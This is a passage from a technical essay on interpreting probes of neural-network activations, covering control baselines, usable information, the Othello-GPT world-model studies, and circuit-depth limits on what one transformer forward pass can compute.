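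| What the classifier predicts | Word-count control | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive level of a question | 73% | 90% |
| Emotion in a description | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Capabilities that a request needs | 83.3% | 94.0% |
| The same, with misleading wording | 38.6% | 60.5% |

The probe scores higher than the word-count control in every row, but on the ordinary tests the control gets most of the probe's score from the words alone. The misleading requests are more informative, because on them the control's score falls by about 45 percentage points and the probe's by about 34. The probe evidently uses information beyond the words, though its large drop suggests that it relies on them too, unless these requests were also harder in other ways.

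Experimenters can also design the data so that individual words don't give away the answer. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used pairs of sentences that share the same morally loaded verb, so that only the context distinguishes right from wrong. On sentence constructions absent from training, the probe scored 0.85 and a word-count classifier scored 0.60. The outcome can also depend on the model. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five models for factors that people use in assigning blame, such as intention. The probes beat a TF-IDF control across most layers only in the three larger models.

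It is tempting to subtract the control's score from the probe's and credit the network with the rest. Suppose, though, that a control gets 70 out of 100 examples right, and the probe also gets 70 right, but not the same 70. The difference is zero even though the layer contains something that the input doesn't readily give. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore train one probe on the input embedding B joined to the layer's activations h, and another on B joined to a list of zeros. The layer's contribution is then

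score with [B; h] − score with [B; 0].

Plain subtraction suggested that the later layers of RoBERTa, an earlier language model, lose information about parts of speech. The new measure showed that the lost information was what the embedding already provided, while the information the layers had added lasted into deeper layers.

### The best score a shortcut could get

A word-count classifier that scores 73% shows that counting words can get at least 73%, but more training data or a better design might raise the score. For some kinds of shortcut, however, we can work out the best possible score, such as the 75% for Leung's negated sentences, and check whether the probe exceeds it.

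An experiment in 2026 tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, tracks the state of a login page. The experimenters generated about 4,000 sessions in which a user logs in, logs out or enters a wrong password, with irrelevant events in between. Three failed attempts lock the account permanently, but logging out resets the count. The text never states whether the account is locked or the user is logged in, so a reader has to infer both from the events. A linear probe on the model's activations picked the correct one of six states 88.6% of the time. A classifier given only the text was right 76.9% of the time. Much of the probe's success could therefore have come from information about which events had occurred, regardless of their order.

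In some sessions, the order of events doesn't affect the state. A session with only three failed attempts always leaves the account locked. But after one login and one logout, the user may be logged in or out, depending on which came last. The experimenters picked out all the positions where the same events in a different order could have led to a different state.

We can calculate how well any order-blind method could do at these positions. Let b be the collection of events so far, ignoring order, and let y be the state. A method that sees only b can do no better than name the most common state for each b, so its accuracy is at most

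Σ_b P(b) · max_y P(y | b).

If 60% of the sessions with one login and one logout ended with the user logged out, for example, a method that used only the numbers of logins and logouts could get at most 60% of them right. Over all the ambiguous positions, the maximum for such a method was 60.4%, while the probe scored 80.8%.

No order-blind shortcut can explain that 20-point gap, including shortcuts nobody has thought of. An ordinary control couldn't have established this, because a probe can beat the control without beating every order-blind shortcut. The experimenters trained a word-count classifier, and it scored 53% at the ambiguous positions, 7 points below an ideal order-blind method.

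The ceiling doesn't cover shortcuts that make some use of order. A method that used only the most recent login or logout could often name the right state without following the whole session. The probe's mistakes suggest that the model may have been doing something like this. To tell "two failures" from "locked", the model has to keep a count and reset it at the right moments. At ambiguous positions, the probe told the two states apart 50.8% of the time, no better than chance, and probes at other layers did not do meaningfully better. The probe identified "two failures" 82% of the time right after a failed attempt, but only 10% of the time after five to eight turns that changed nothing about the account.

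A probe's mistakes can also show whether it is reading a definite correlate at all. A probe that reads the ratio rule's answer to a knapsack problem will make the ratio rule's mistakes, and so will a second probe trained on different examples. The experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the login data and compared their answers in the cases where the original probe had confused "two failures" with "locked". The new probes agreed in only 34% of these cases, so the model was probably not storing a wrong count that the probes could read.

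The same approach would work for the knapsack experiment. The experimenter can run the ratio rule on every problem to see where it fails, then choose training and test problems so that the rule is right on half of the close calls. A probe that had access only to the rule's choice would score about 50% on those items, so any reliable improvement would have to come from other information. Using only the failures would be a mistake, because a probe could then do well by reading the rule's choice on the close calls and reversing it.

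### Correlates that are as hard as the answer

The proposer of the knapsack experiment could accept all of this and still reply that whatever predicts the answer to a hard problem may also be hard to compute. Suppose the network computes, for each item, the best total value of any selection that includes it minus the best total value of any selection that leaves it out. In the three-item example, this difference is 9 − 10 = −1 for item A and 10 − 9 = +1 for both B and C. A linear probe can read the solution off the signs of these differences, even though they are not the solution. To compute them, the network would have to solve two slightly smaller knapsack problems for each item.

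The inequality from the previous section can take account of easy and hard correlates alike if we allow for imperfect accuracy. Let a be the accuracy of the probe, and let D_a(f) be the smallest depth of any circuit, within the size limit, that reaches accuracy a on the test distribution. Then

depth of network ≥ D_a(f) − depth of probe.

If the ratio rule gets 90% of the items right, then D_0.9(f) is at most the depth of the ratio rule, and a probe with 90% accuracy shows only a few layers of work. The proposer's reply succeeds if no shallow method matches the probe's accuracy on the test inputs. A shortcut ceiling is partial evidence for this, because it covers all methods of one kind, such as those that ignore order. Proving it for every shallow method would require a lower bound on depth that holds on average over the test inputs, and such bounds are rare.

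How impressive a given accuracy is therefore depends heavily on the problem. No known quick method can take the product of two large random primes, p and q, and predict p mod 3 noticeably better than guessing, so even 60% accuracy on new examples would be remarkable. On ten-item knapsack problems, 90% accuracy per item may mean very little.

The reply is weakest for the targets that matter most in monitoring, such as truth and deception. Once the model has retrieved the relevant fact, recognising a false statement may take only a few more serial steps, so limiting the probe's depth rules out hardly any other explanations. Researchers then have to identify the likely correlates and test for them separately, as von Klinski and colleagues did with obedience to instructions.

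## The view that a probe measures how accessible an answer is

The first two views disagree about what a probe detects in the activations. On the third view, the answer's presence there is unsurprising because the input already determines it. For example, the text of a knapsack problem determines the best selection, and no layer can add to that information. A layer can only put the information into a form from which a simple readout can extract the answer, and a probe's accuracy measures how accessible the answer has become.

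### No layer adds information

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and seeing the coin removes it. If T is the quantity we want to know and R is what we observe, the information that R carries about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after observing R. This remaining uncertainty is that of an ideal observer, who knows exactly how T depends on R and has unlimited time to work it out.

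According to the data-processing inequality, if R is a function of X, then R can't carry more information about T than X does, i.e. I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X). An ideal observer who has X can compute R, so having R instead can't be an advantage. A network computes its activations from the input and fixed weights, so the inequality holds at every layer. Facts that the network learned in training don't change this, because the ideal observer already knows them.

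In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, an earlier language model. BERT's activations can't carry more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They almost certainly don't carry less, because different sentences practically never produce exactly the same activations, so an ideal observer could recover the sentence from its activations.

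If a probe is meant to estimate Shannon information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however large it is. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this conclusion and argued that, in terms of information, a probe that extracts the grammar is no different from one that learns the task on its own. They recognised that this makes probing seem of doubtful value, and called for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

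By this standard, the ideal readout for the knapsack experiment would be a program that solves knapsack problems. It would score 100% at the input embedding, and also at the last layer if the layers in between had lost no information, but it would reveal nothing about what those layers had computed. Hewitt and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which every possible sentence has its own number. That number carries as much Shannon information about the sentence's grammar as BERT's activations do, but it is much less useful.

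### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal observer with a limited one. We first choose a set V of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is

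H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach or approach.

The quantity being averaged is a penalty. It is 0 bits if the predictor gave the correct answer a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and 2 bits for a quarter. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average penalty without any input. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

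The set V must include predictors that ignore the input, so that extra input never makes the observer worse off. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information.

With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Suppose we want to sort intercepted RSA-encrypted messages by topic. An ideal observer could break the encryption, so the encrypted messages carry as much Shannon information about the topic as the originals. But if V contains only ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted messages provide almost no usable information, while the decrypted messages provide a lot. The argument for the data-processing inequality fails here because it assumed that an observer who has X can carry out the computation unaided, and a text classifier can't decrypt the messages.

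Unlike Shannon information, the usable information between two variables can depend on which one is used to predict the other. If V contains everything a computer can do in polynomial time, two large primes provide full usable information about their product, since multiplying is quick, but the product provides very little about the primes if factoring is hard.

We can estimate usable information by training a probe and measuring its average penalty on new examples. Xu and colleagues proved that the error of such estimates shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, and that the guarantee is tighter for simpler sets of predictors.

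### From 0 bits to 1 with a single unit

Let a and b be two independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function, exclusive or (XOR), is the "exactly one" case from the first section, which no threshold unit can compute. If we draw the four combinations of a and b as the corners of a square, each answer occupies one diagonal, so no straight line separates the two answers.

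Together, a and b determine y, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it. To find the *linear* usable information, write the probe's score as

s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c,

where a positive score favours y = 1 and a score of zero gives both answers a probability of one half. Whatever the weights,

s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1),

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. A good probe would need high scores on the left and low scores on the right, but the two sums are always equal. Any confidence in the correct answer at some corners therefore comes with an equal amount of confidence in the wrong answer at others. Confident mistakes cost more than equally confident successes save, so the best linear probe gives a score of zero everywhere. Its average penalty is 1 bit, the same as without any input, so the linear usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

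A probe that detects "at least one" is more accurate than guessing because it gets three of the four corners right, as with the negated sentences earlier. But if it scores the correct answer 1 higher than the wrong one at each of those three corners, it scores the wrong answer 3 higher at the fourth. Its average penalty is then 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing.

Now let the network add one hidden unit h, the threshold unit from the first section that detects "both" and so computes AND.

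| a | b | y (exactly one) | h (both) | a + b − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column matches y, so a linear probe on a, b and h with a threshold of 0.5 is always right. If we multiply its weights by 10, its average penalty falls to about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like. The linear usable information is now 1 bit, and the Shannon information is still 1 bit.

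XOR needs two layers of threshold units, which is the smallest depth that a network and a probe can split between them. The network supplies one layer and the readout supplies the other. A probe with its own hidden layer would have found 1 bit in a and b alone, because it could compute h itself. It would succeed whether or not the network had done anything.

### Black and white discs in Othello

The same missing step caused a misreading of a real network. In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

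Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. It learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or the board. Only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. A version trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

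Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLU units were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

Another possible explanation is that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, raises this possibility again. The probe might have done the last part of the computation, but it can't have done all of it, because the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on a version of the model with random weights.

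Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found that the useful distinction for Othello-GPT, which predicts moves for both players, is between discs that belong to the player about to move and discs that belong to the opponent. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy. With the old labels, their linear probes reached 75.0% and their nonlinear probes 98.7%.

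To convert the new labels into the old ones, we need to know whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Disc is | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine", and let t be 1 if it is White's turn. The disc is black when exactly one of m and t is 1, so its colour is the XOR of the two. For an occupied square, one ReLU unit is enough to compute this:

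black = m + t − 2 · ReLU(m + t − 1).

The nonlinear probes had a whole layer of such units. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculated that they read "mine" and the player to move, and combined the two by XOR. He had good evidence that the linear probe lacked only this XOR. A linear probe for black and white was almost perfect if he trained it only on odd-numbered moves or only on even-numbered ones. With the turn fixed, "black" always means "mine" or always means "yours", so no XOR is needed. When he mixed odd and even moves, the direction in activation space that stood for black on one move stood for white on the next, and no single set of weights could fit both.

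The result settled a disagreement. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

A method that ignores all the flips does better than the 75% from the linear black-and-white probes, so that score is weak evidence of partial success. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not which discs had changed colour. These classifiers labelled 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, compared with 74% for a linear probe on Othello-GPT. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the classifiers scored 81% and the linear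 probe 99%. Othello-GPT had therefore computed the flips, which are the hard part of the problem, and the nonlinear probe in the first study had added one easy step at the end.

### What counts as linear

A linear probe's failure can mean that the answer is one step of computation away. Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which quantity the probe is trained to predict. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe can read the squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, but not the distance itself. It would be odd to call this a nonlinear representation of distance if the model uses only the square.

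Later work found more structure in Othello-GPT without needing a deeper readout. An ordinary set of linear probes treats "D3 is mine" and "D4 is mine" as unrelated targets. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three labels. It turns the activations into a matrix B by a linear map, and scores each combination as

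rᵀBf.

After training, r and f are fixed, so each of the new probe's scores is still a weighted sum of the activations, as in an ordinary linear probe. The new probe has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes, and also reaches 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues could recover the ordinary probes' weights from it. Sharing parts between targets reduces a probe's capacity to memorise but does not change its share of the depth budget.

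Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property, and a probe's score as a test of that hypothesis. Testing two such hypotheses can be informative. In the XOR example, a linear probe recovers 0 bits from the inputs and 1 bit after the hidden unit, while a probe with a hidden layer recovers 1 bit in both places. The gap between the two probes' scores shows how much more of the answer one extra layer can recover. The nonlinear probe's score alone can't show whether the network has done any of the computation.

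### What a layer adds to a baseline

If accessibility is what matters, we can ask how much of it a layer has added. The conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, described earlier, compares a probe on a baseline B and the layer's activations h with a probe on B alone. In terms of usable information, it estimates

H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

The XOR example shows why the first probe needs both the baseline and the layer. Suppose the baseline is a and b, and the layer contains only the AND unit h. When h is 1, y is 0, and when h is 0, y is 1 two times out of three, so h alone provides 0.31 bits of usable information about y. The baseline provides 0 bits, so subtraction would give 0.31 bits for the layer. But a linear probe on a, b and h together recovers the full bit, so the conditional measure gives 1 bit, the amount that became readable when the network added h.

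For Othello-GPT, Garg used a summary of the moves that leaves out flips as the baseline. Adding the model's activations to this baseline lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points when the squares were labeled black and white. When they were labeled "mine" and "yours", it raised accuracy by 18 points, from 81% to 99%.

The gain also depends on how much there was to gain. Garg demonstrated this with small transformers that estimate an effect by combining the results of several studies. To weight the studies correctly, the model has to infer how much their true effects differ. A linear probe for this quantity explained 64% of its variance beyond the baseline on ordinary data, but only 34% on data with noisier studies. It might seem that the model's representation had deteriorated. But even a linear readout of the best available summary of the full input could explain only 36%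 on the noisier data, compared with 66% before. Garg therefore divides the gain by the largest gain that the input allows:

(score with baseline and activations − score with baseline) / (best possible score − score with baseline).

This share was 97% on the ordinary data and 95% on the noisier data, so almost all of the drop came from the data.

### A probe shaped like the next component

A linear probe is a natural choice at a network's last layer, since the model's own output step is a weighted sum followed by a softmax. In the middle of the network, the components that read the activations may be able to extract more or less than a linear probe can. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that reads the layer. The probe's score then estimates how much that component *could*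 extract.

Pimentel and colleagues applied this to attention heads, each of which gives every word a set of weights over the other words. They trained a new head so that its weights would indicate a sentence's grammatical structure, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. With BERT's activations as input, the new head extracted up to 28.0 bits, or 90%. A more restricted probe, modelled on earlier work, extracted only 23 bits and so underestimated how much a head could extract. With activations from an untrained transformer, a head could not extract most of the structure.

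None of BERT's own heads computed weights that closely resembled the trees. The 28.0 bits are therefore an upper limit on what one head could take from that layer, and they don't establish whether the model uses the information.

In Othello-GPT, a linear probe is a fair guide to what a single neuron in the next feed-forward network can detect, because the neuron responds to a weighted sum of its inputs. By this measure, no neuron there could reliably detect a black disc on both players' turns. But the whole feed-forward network has a hidden layer, like the nonlinear probes of the first study, so it could compute the disc's colour and pass it on. The success of those probes was therefore evidence that the next layer could compute the colour, but not that the model had already done so.

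### Bits and steps

Someone who holds this third view can agree with much of what the proposer of the knapsack experiment says. If a linear probe finds almost none of the answer in the input and all of it at layer 20, the layers in between must have made the answer accessible, because the probe was equally weak in both places. Hewitt and colleagues describe both BERT and decryption as doing useful "work" for whoever reads the output. Comparing the probe's results at the two places doesn't require a proof that the problem is hard. It also gives a reason to keep the readout simple, which the proposer had assumed.

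On this view, a probe's score does not measure how much work the network did. In the XOR example, linear usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 when the network adds a single unit. In the factoring example, a probe that reads p mod 3 from the activations would also show a rise from about 0 bits to 1, although the network would have done something that no known method does quickly. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate argument about the depth of each problem, which is D(f) in the first view's inequality.

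*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even on an Othello-GPT with one layer. Intuition about depth may mislead here, because working out the board from dozens of moves and their flips seems like a long serial calculation.

A rise in accessibility doesn't show that the network computed the answer for a purpose. Networks can make some XORs linearly readable without an apparent need for them, and a probe's score doesn't distinguish these from results the model later uses.

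The view matters most to the refusal experiment if the probe stops working. Suppose refusal training leaves the model's search for the best selection intact but changes the format of the result, so that an activation now records whether an item's status differs from the previous item's. A linear probe could read the first item's status and every difference, but even a newly trained one would fail on the second item, because recovering its status takes an XOR. A probe with one hidden layer would succeed, and the experimenter would have to decide whether the model or the probe had solved the problem, even though the model had done all but one step.

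## Whether the problem really needs many serial steps

The proposer's inequality takes the network's contribution to be the depth a problem needs minus the probe's own step, so it is only as strong as the lower bound on that depth. The 0-1 knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for every instance would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. NP-hardness concerns how total running time grows on the worst inputs, so it gives no minimum depth for a problem with ten items.

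### Ten items in three layers

Three layers of threshold units can solve every ten-item problem if they are wide enough. The problem consists of 21 numbers: ten weights, ten values and the limit. If all 21 are available in one place, the network can evaluate all 1,024 selections at once.

1. For each selection, one unit adds up the weights and outputs 1 if the total is over the limit. For each of the 523,776 pairs of selections, another unit compares their total values. If the values are equal, the selection that comes earlier in a fixed list wins.
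2. For each selection S and each rival T, one unit outputs 1 if T is too heavy or loses to S on value. This takes 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 units.
3. For each selection S, one unit outputs 1 if S is within the limit and all 1,023 of its second-layer units output 1. Exactly one selection passes.

A linear probe can then compute whether an item goes in the bag by adding up the outputs for the 512 selections that contain it. In the earlier three-item example, items B and C together are worth $10. The three selections worth more all weigh over 5 kg, so the selection of B and C passes every comparison. Item A alone is worth $9, so it fails the comparison with B and C.

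The three layers and the probe have a combined depth of 33 under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules for counting gates, while most layers of Gemma 3 27B are each 185 gates deep. So we can't use the inequality to attribute more than three layers of threshold units to the network, however well a probe does on ten-item problems.

The second layer would be far too wide for a real model. Its width of 1,047,552 is about 195 times the 5,376 activations per token in Gemma 3 27B, whereas feed-forward layers are usually only a few times wider than the activation vector.

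However, a model can save width by using more layers. A ReLU unit can pass on the larger of two numbers a and b, because the larger one equals a + ReLU(b − a). So after one layer has found the overweight selections and lowered their values, the network can find the highest value by comparing values in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair. With 1,024 selections this takes ten layers, the first with 512 units and the last with one. A final layer compares each selection with the highest value. That makes 12 layers of at most 1,024 units each, with about 3,100 activations in total. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so an exhaustive search of a ten-item knapsack would fit inside it, given precise enough arithmetic, though training might never find such a solution.

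### Fifty items

There are about 10¹⁵ possible selections from fifty items. Comparing every pair of selections would take about 6 × 10²⁹ units, more than the 10²⁶ gates that Sheffield and colleagues allow in a circuit. The tournament would need about 10¹⁵ units in its widest layer. A more efficient search lists the selections from each half of the items and then matches the two lists, but each list has 33.5 million entries. No current model could do any of these computations in one pass.

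Even so, the problem can take few serial steps if the numbers are small. Suppose the weights are whole kilograms and the limit is 100 kg. For any group of items, we can list the best value for each weight allowance from 0 to 100 kg. To merge two groups, we try every way of splitting each allowance between them. There are at most 101 splits per allowance, and we can try them all in parallel. Fifty single items become 25 pairs, and after six rounds of merging we have one list for all fifty, whose entry for 100 kg is the best total value. If only one selection achieves that value, we can find its items by repeating the calculation with each item left out, again in parallel, and checking which omissions lower the total.

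The method becomes impractical when the weights have many digits, since a weight limit of 10¹⁵ would require lists with 10¹⁵ entries. An experimenter who wants a hard knapsack problem therefore needs long numbers as well as many items. But if no circuit of the model's size can solve the problem, the probe will fail too. The experiment is informative only when the whole network can solve the problem but a few layers can't.

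### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists avoid fixing a problem size and ask instead how depth must grow with the length of the input, n. They study families of circuits, with one circuit for each n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a family can solve under three conditions:

- the depth stays the same as n grows,
- the number of gates grows only polynomially,
- the gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, each with any number of inputs.

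A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so it is a simple threshold unit. TC⁰ includes adding n numbers, multiplication, division and sorting.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single forward pass of a transformer lies in TC⁰. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions: the number of layers is fixed, the length of the text grows at most polynomially with n, and the number of bits per activation grows at most in proportion to log n. If the number of bits is fixed as well, the pass lies in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and provably can't determine whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. A linear probe adds one threshold unit per answer, so the network and probe together are still in TC⁰.

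So if a problem lies outside TC⁰, no fixed transformer with a linear probe can solve it at every length. But this doesn't limit what a transformer can do at one particular length, where a large enough circuit can act as a lookup table. A fixed depth can also be large. A comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) points out that networks described as shallow still have hundreds of layers.

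The next class up is NC¹, in which gates have at most two inputs and depth may grow in proportion to log n. It contains all of TC⁰, and most theorists believe it also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved this.

### Parallel shortcuts to step-by-step processes

A process that people would follow one step at a time may not need to be computed that way. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied processes in which each input changes a system from one of finitely many states to another:

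state after step t = δ(state after step t − 1, input t),

where δ is a fixed rule. Following the rule directly takes T serial steps for T inputs. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T a shortcut. It is an exact solution, not a guess based on a clue.

The login sessions from earlier are an example, with six possible states. We can write each event as a list of six entries that gives the next state for every state the account might be in. We can then combine the lists for two neighbouring events into one without knowing the state before them. Combining in pairs turns a hundred lists into 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. After these seven rounds, the network can look up the final state without computing the states in between one after another.

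Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate T steps of any finite-state process with depth proportional to log T and width that grows at most with the square of the number of states. For many processes, the depth doesn't have to grow with T at all. For example, a single layer can tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s by counting them with attention and checking the count in its feed-forward network. Depth also doesn't have to grow with T for any process that can be built by linking counters and resettable memories, although the width may grow very fast with the number of states.

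The known exceptions involve permutations. Suppose a series of instructions rearranges five cups in a row, and the task is to find their final order. If each instruction amounts to an even number of swaps, there are 60 possible rearrangements, which form the group A₅. Combining n of them is called the word problem of A₅. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem and others like it are among the hardest in NC¹, as Huang, Wen and colleagues explain in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). A fixed-depth solution would put all of NC¹ inside TC⁰.

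Training often finds shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 processes, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, the best of 20 training runs got over 99% of new sequences right. This included A₅, for which the depth only has to grow with log T, where T is the sequence length. Processes with more complicated permutations needed deeper networks. The models hadn't memorised the answers, because they were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible.

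These solutions were brittle. A model trained to detect whether a string has an odd number of 1s became less accurate when 1s were rarer or more common than in training, and when the strings were longer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model counted the 1s and had not learned to handle unfamiliar counts.

The proposer can't infer D(f) from the length of the obvious procedure. A probe that gives the final state after 100 events may show only that the model did about seven rounds of work, or just one.

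### Depth against width

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to follow any finite-state process for n steps. They also showed that 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough for graph connectivity on n points, which means deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point to another. The model first finds all pairs of points connected by at most one link, then by at most two, four, eight, and so on, checking every possible midpoint at once each time the limit doubles.

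| Layers | Steps of a finite-state process | Points in a graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion |

(Merrill and Sabharwal give slightly longer processes, 107 and about 440,000 steps, because they leave out the rounding in the formula.)

Two limitations make the graph figures less impressive. Checking every midpoint for every pair requires n³ extra tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points, and the proofs assume an idealised form of attention that ignores all but the highest-scoring tokens. Still, the proofs show that 32 layers can be enough for problems that seem to need a hundred serial steps.

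Adding width to a network of fixed depth helps much less. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on the word problem of A₅ and recorded the longest sequence on which each was at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed at 512, the length n that a network of d layers could handle followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

With six layers and a width of w, it followed

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

Adding about five layers therefore doubles the number of steps a network can handle, while doubling the width adds about seven steps. By the first formula, 24 layers can handle about 313 steps. If the second formula holds far beyond the tested widths, which went up to 1,024, a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to match that.

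Complete proofs that a transformer needs a particular number of layers are rare. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give one that separates one layer from two, and they checked it in Lean. The prompt lists the links of a graph, each as a source followed by a target, and ends with a point that is the source of exactly one link. The model must name that link's target. One layer can't do this efficiently because, when the last token attends to the earlier ones, each target's token doesn't yet contain information about its source. With two layers, the first copies each source onto its target's token, and the second finds the target with the matching source.

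Ma and Sojoudi measure the size of a layer as heads × width × bits of precision. On graphs with N points and a number of links proportional to N², one layer needs a size of at least order N². With two layers, order N log N is enough, even for a full step of depth-first search, in which the model must also avoid visited points and backtrack from dead ends.

The theorem suits the proposer's argument unusually well because its one-layer network already ends in a linear readout. If a linear probe answered such questions perfectly on a model whose layers were too small for the one-layer solution, the model must have used at least two layers. This conclusion doesn't depend on a conjecture, but the theorem guarantees only two layers. Ma and Sojoudi also show by construction that k layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) links in the graph, or 129 links with ten layers. This suggests that a long look-ahead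 may take fewer layers than one might expect, but it doesn't prove that looking 129 links ahead requires ten layers.

### Hard in the worst case, easy on average

A worst-case bound guarantees only that a shallow circuit fails on some inputs. A test set may contain few of these hard inputs, as with the semiprimes that had small factors.

The same can happen with fifty-item knapsack problems. If an experimenter draws weights and values at random, the ratio rule might settle forty items and leave ten close calls. These form a ten-item problem, which the three wide layers can solve.

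He and colleagues define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given depth and size can reach on the task's inputs. This reverses the earlier question of how much depth a given accuracy requires. They call a task maximally serial if, for every fixed depth and polynomial size, the ceiling falls to chance as the inputs get longer.

The word problem of A₅ on random sequences is maximally serial, provided that the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ holds in a slightly strengthened form. The proof relies on a way of disguising one sequence as another. Take any permutations g₁, …, gₙ, choose random permutations h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ by

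hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ.

When we multiply out the new sequence, every h in the middle cancels against its inverse, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂…gₙ)hₙ. The disguised sequence is completely random, but anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original answer from its product. If a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random sequences, we could run it on many disguises of the same sequence in parallel and combine the results. This would solve every sequence, contradicting the conjecture.

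Small changes to the task can give a shallow circuit a shortcut. If nearly every sequence has at most three instructions that move any cups, a shallow circuit can find those three and combine them. If instructions can also make an odd number of swaps, there are 120 possible rearrangements. A circuit can then count the odd instructions to tell whether the result is odd or even, which rules out half the candidates and raises the accuracy of guessing from 1/120 to 1/60.

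In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers without a chain of thought tracked random A₅ sequences for about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives only about 31 steps for eight layers. The measured lengths depend on the model and how it was trained, so a failure at some depth doesn't prove that the problem needs more layers.

A control task in the same experiments supports this. It used another group of 60 elements, for which a shallow circuit can always compute the product. The models without a chain of thought reached only 1/4 accuracy on sequences of 128, because they had not learned that circuit in training. Larger models can fail for yet other reasons. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters got at most 3% of A₅ problems right without written reasoning, even with only four permutations. A four-layer network can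 easily do four steps, so a lack of depth can't explain these failures.

### Proven and conjectured bounds

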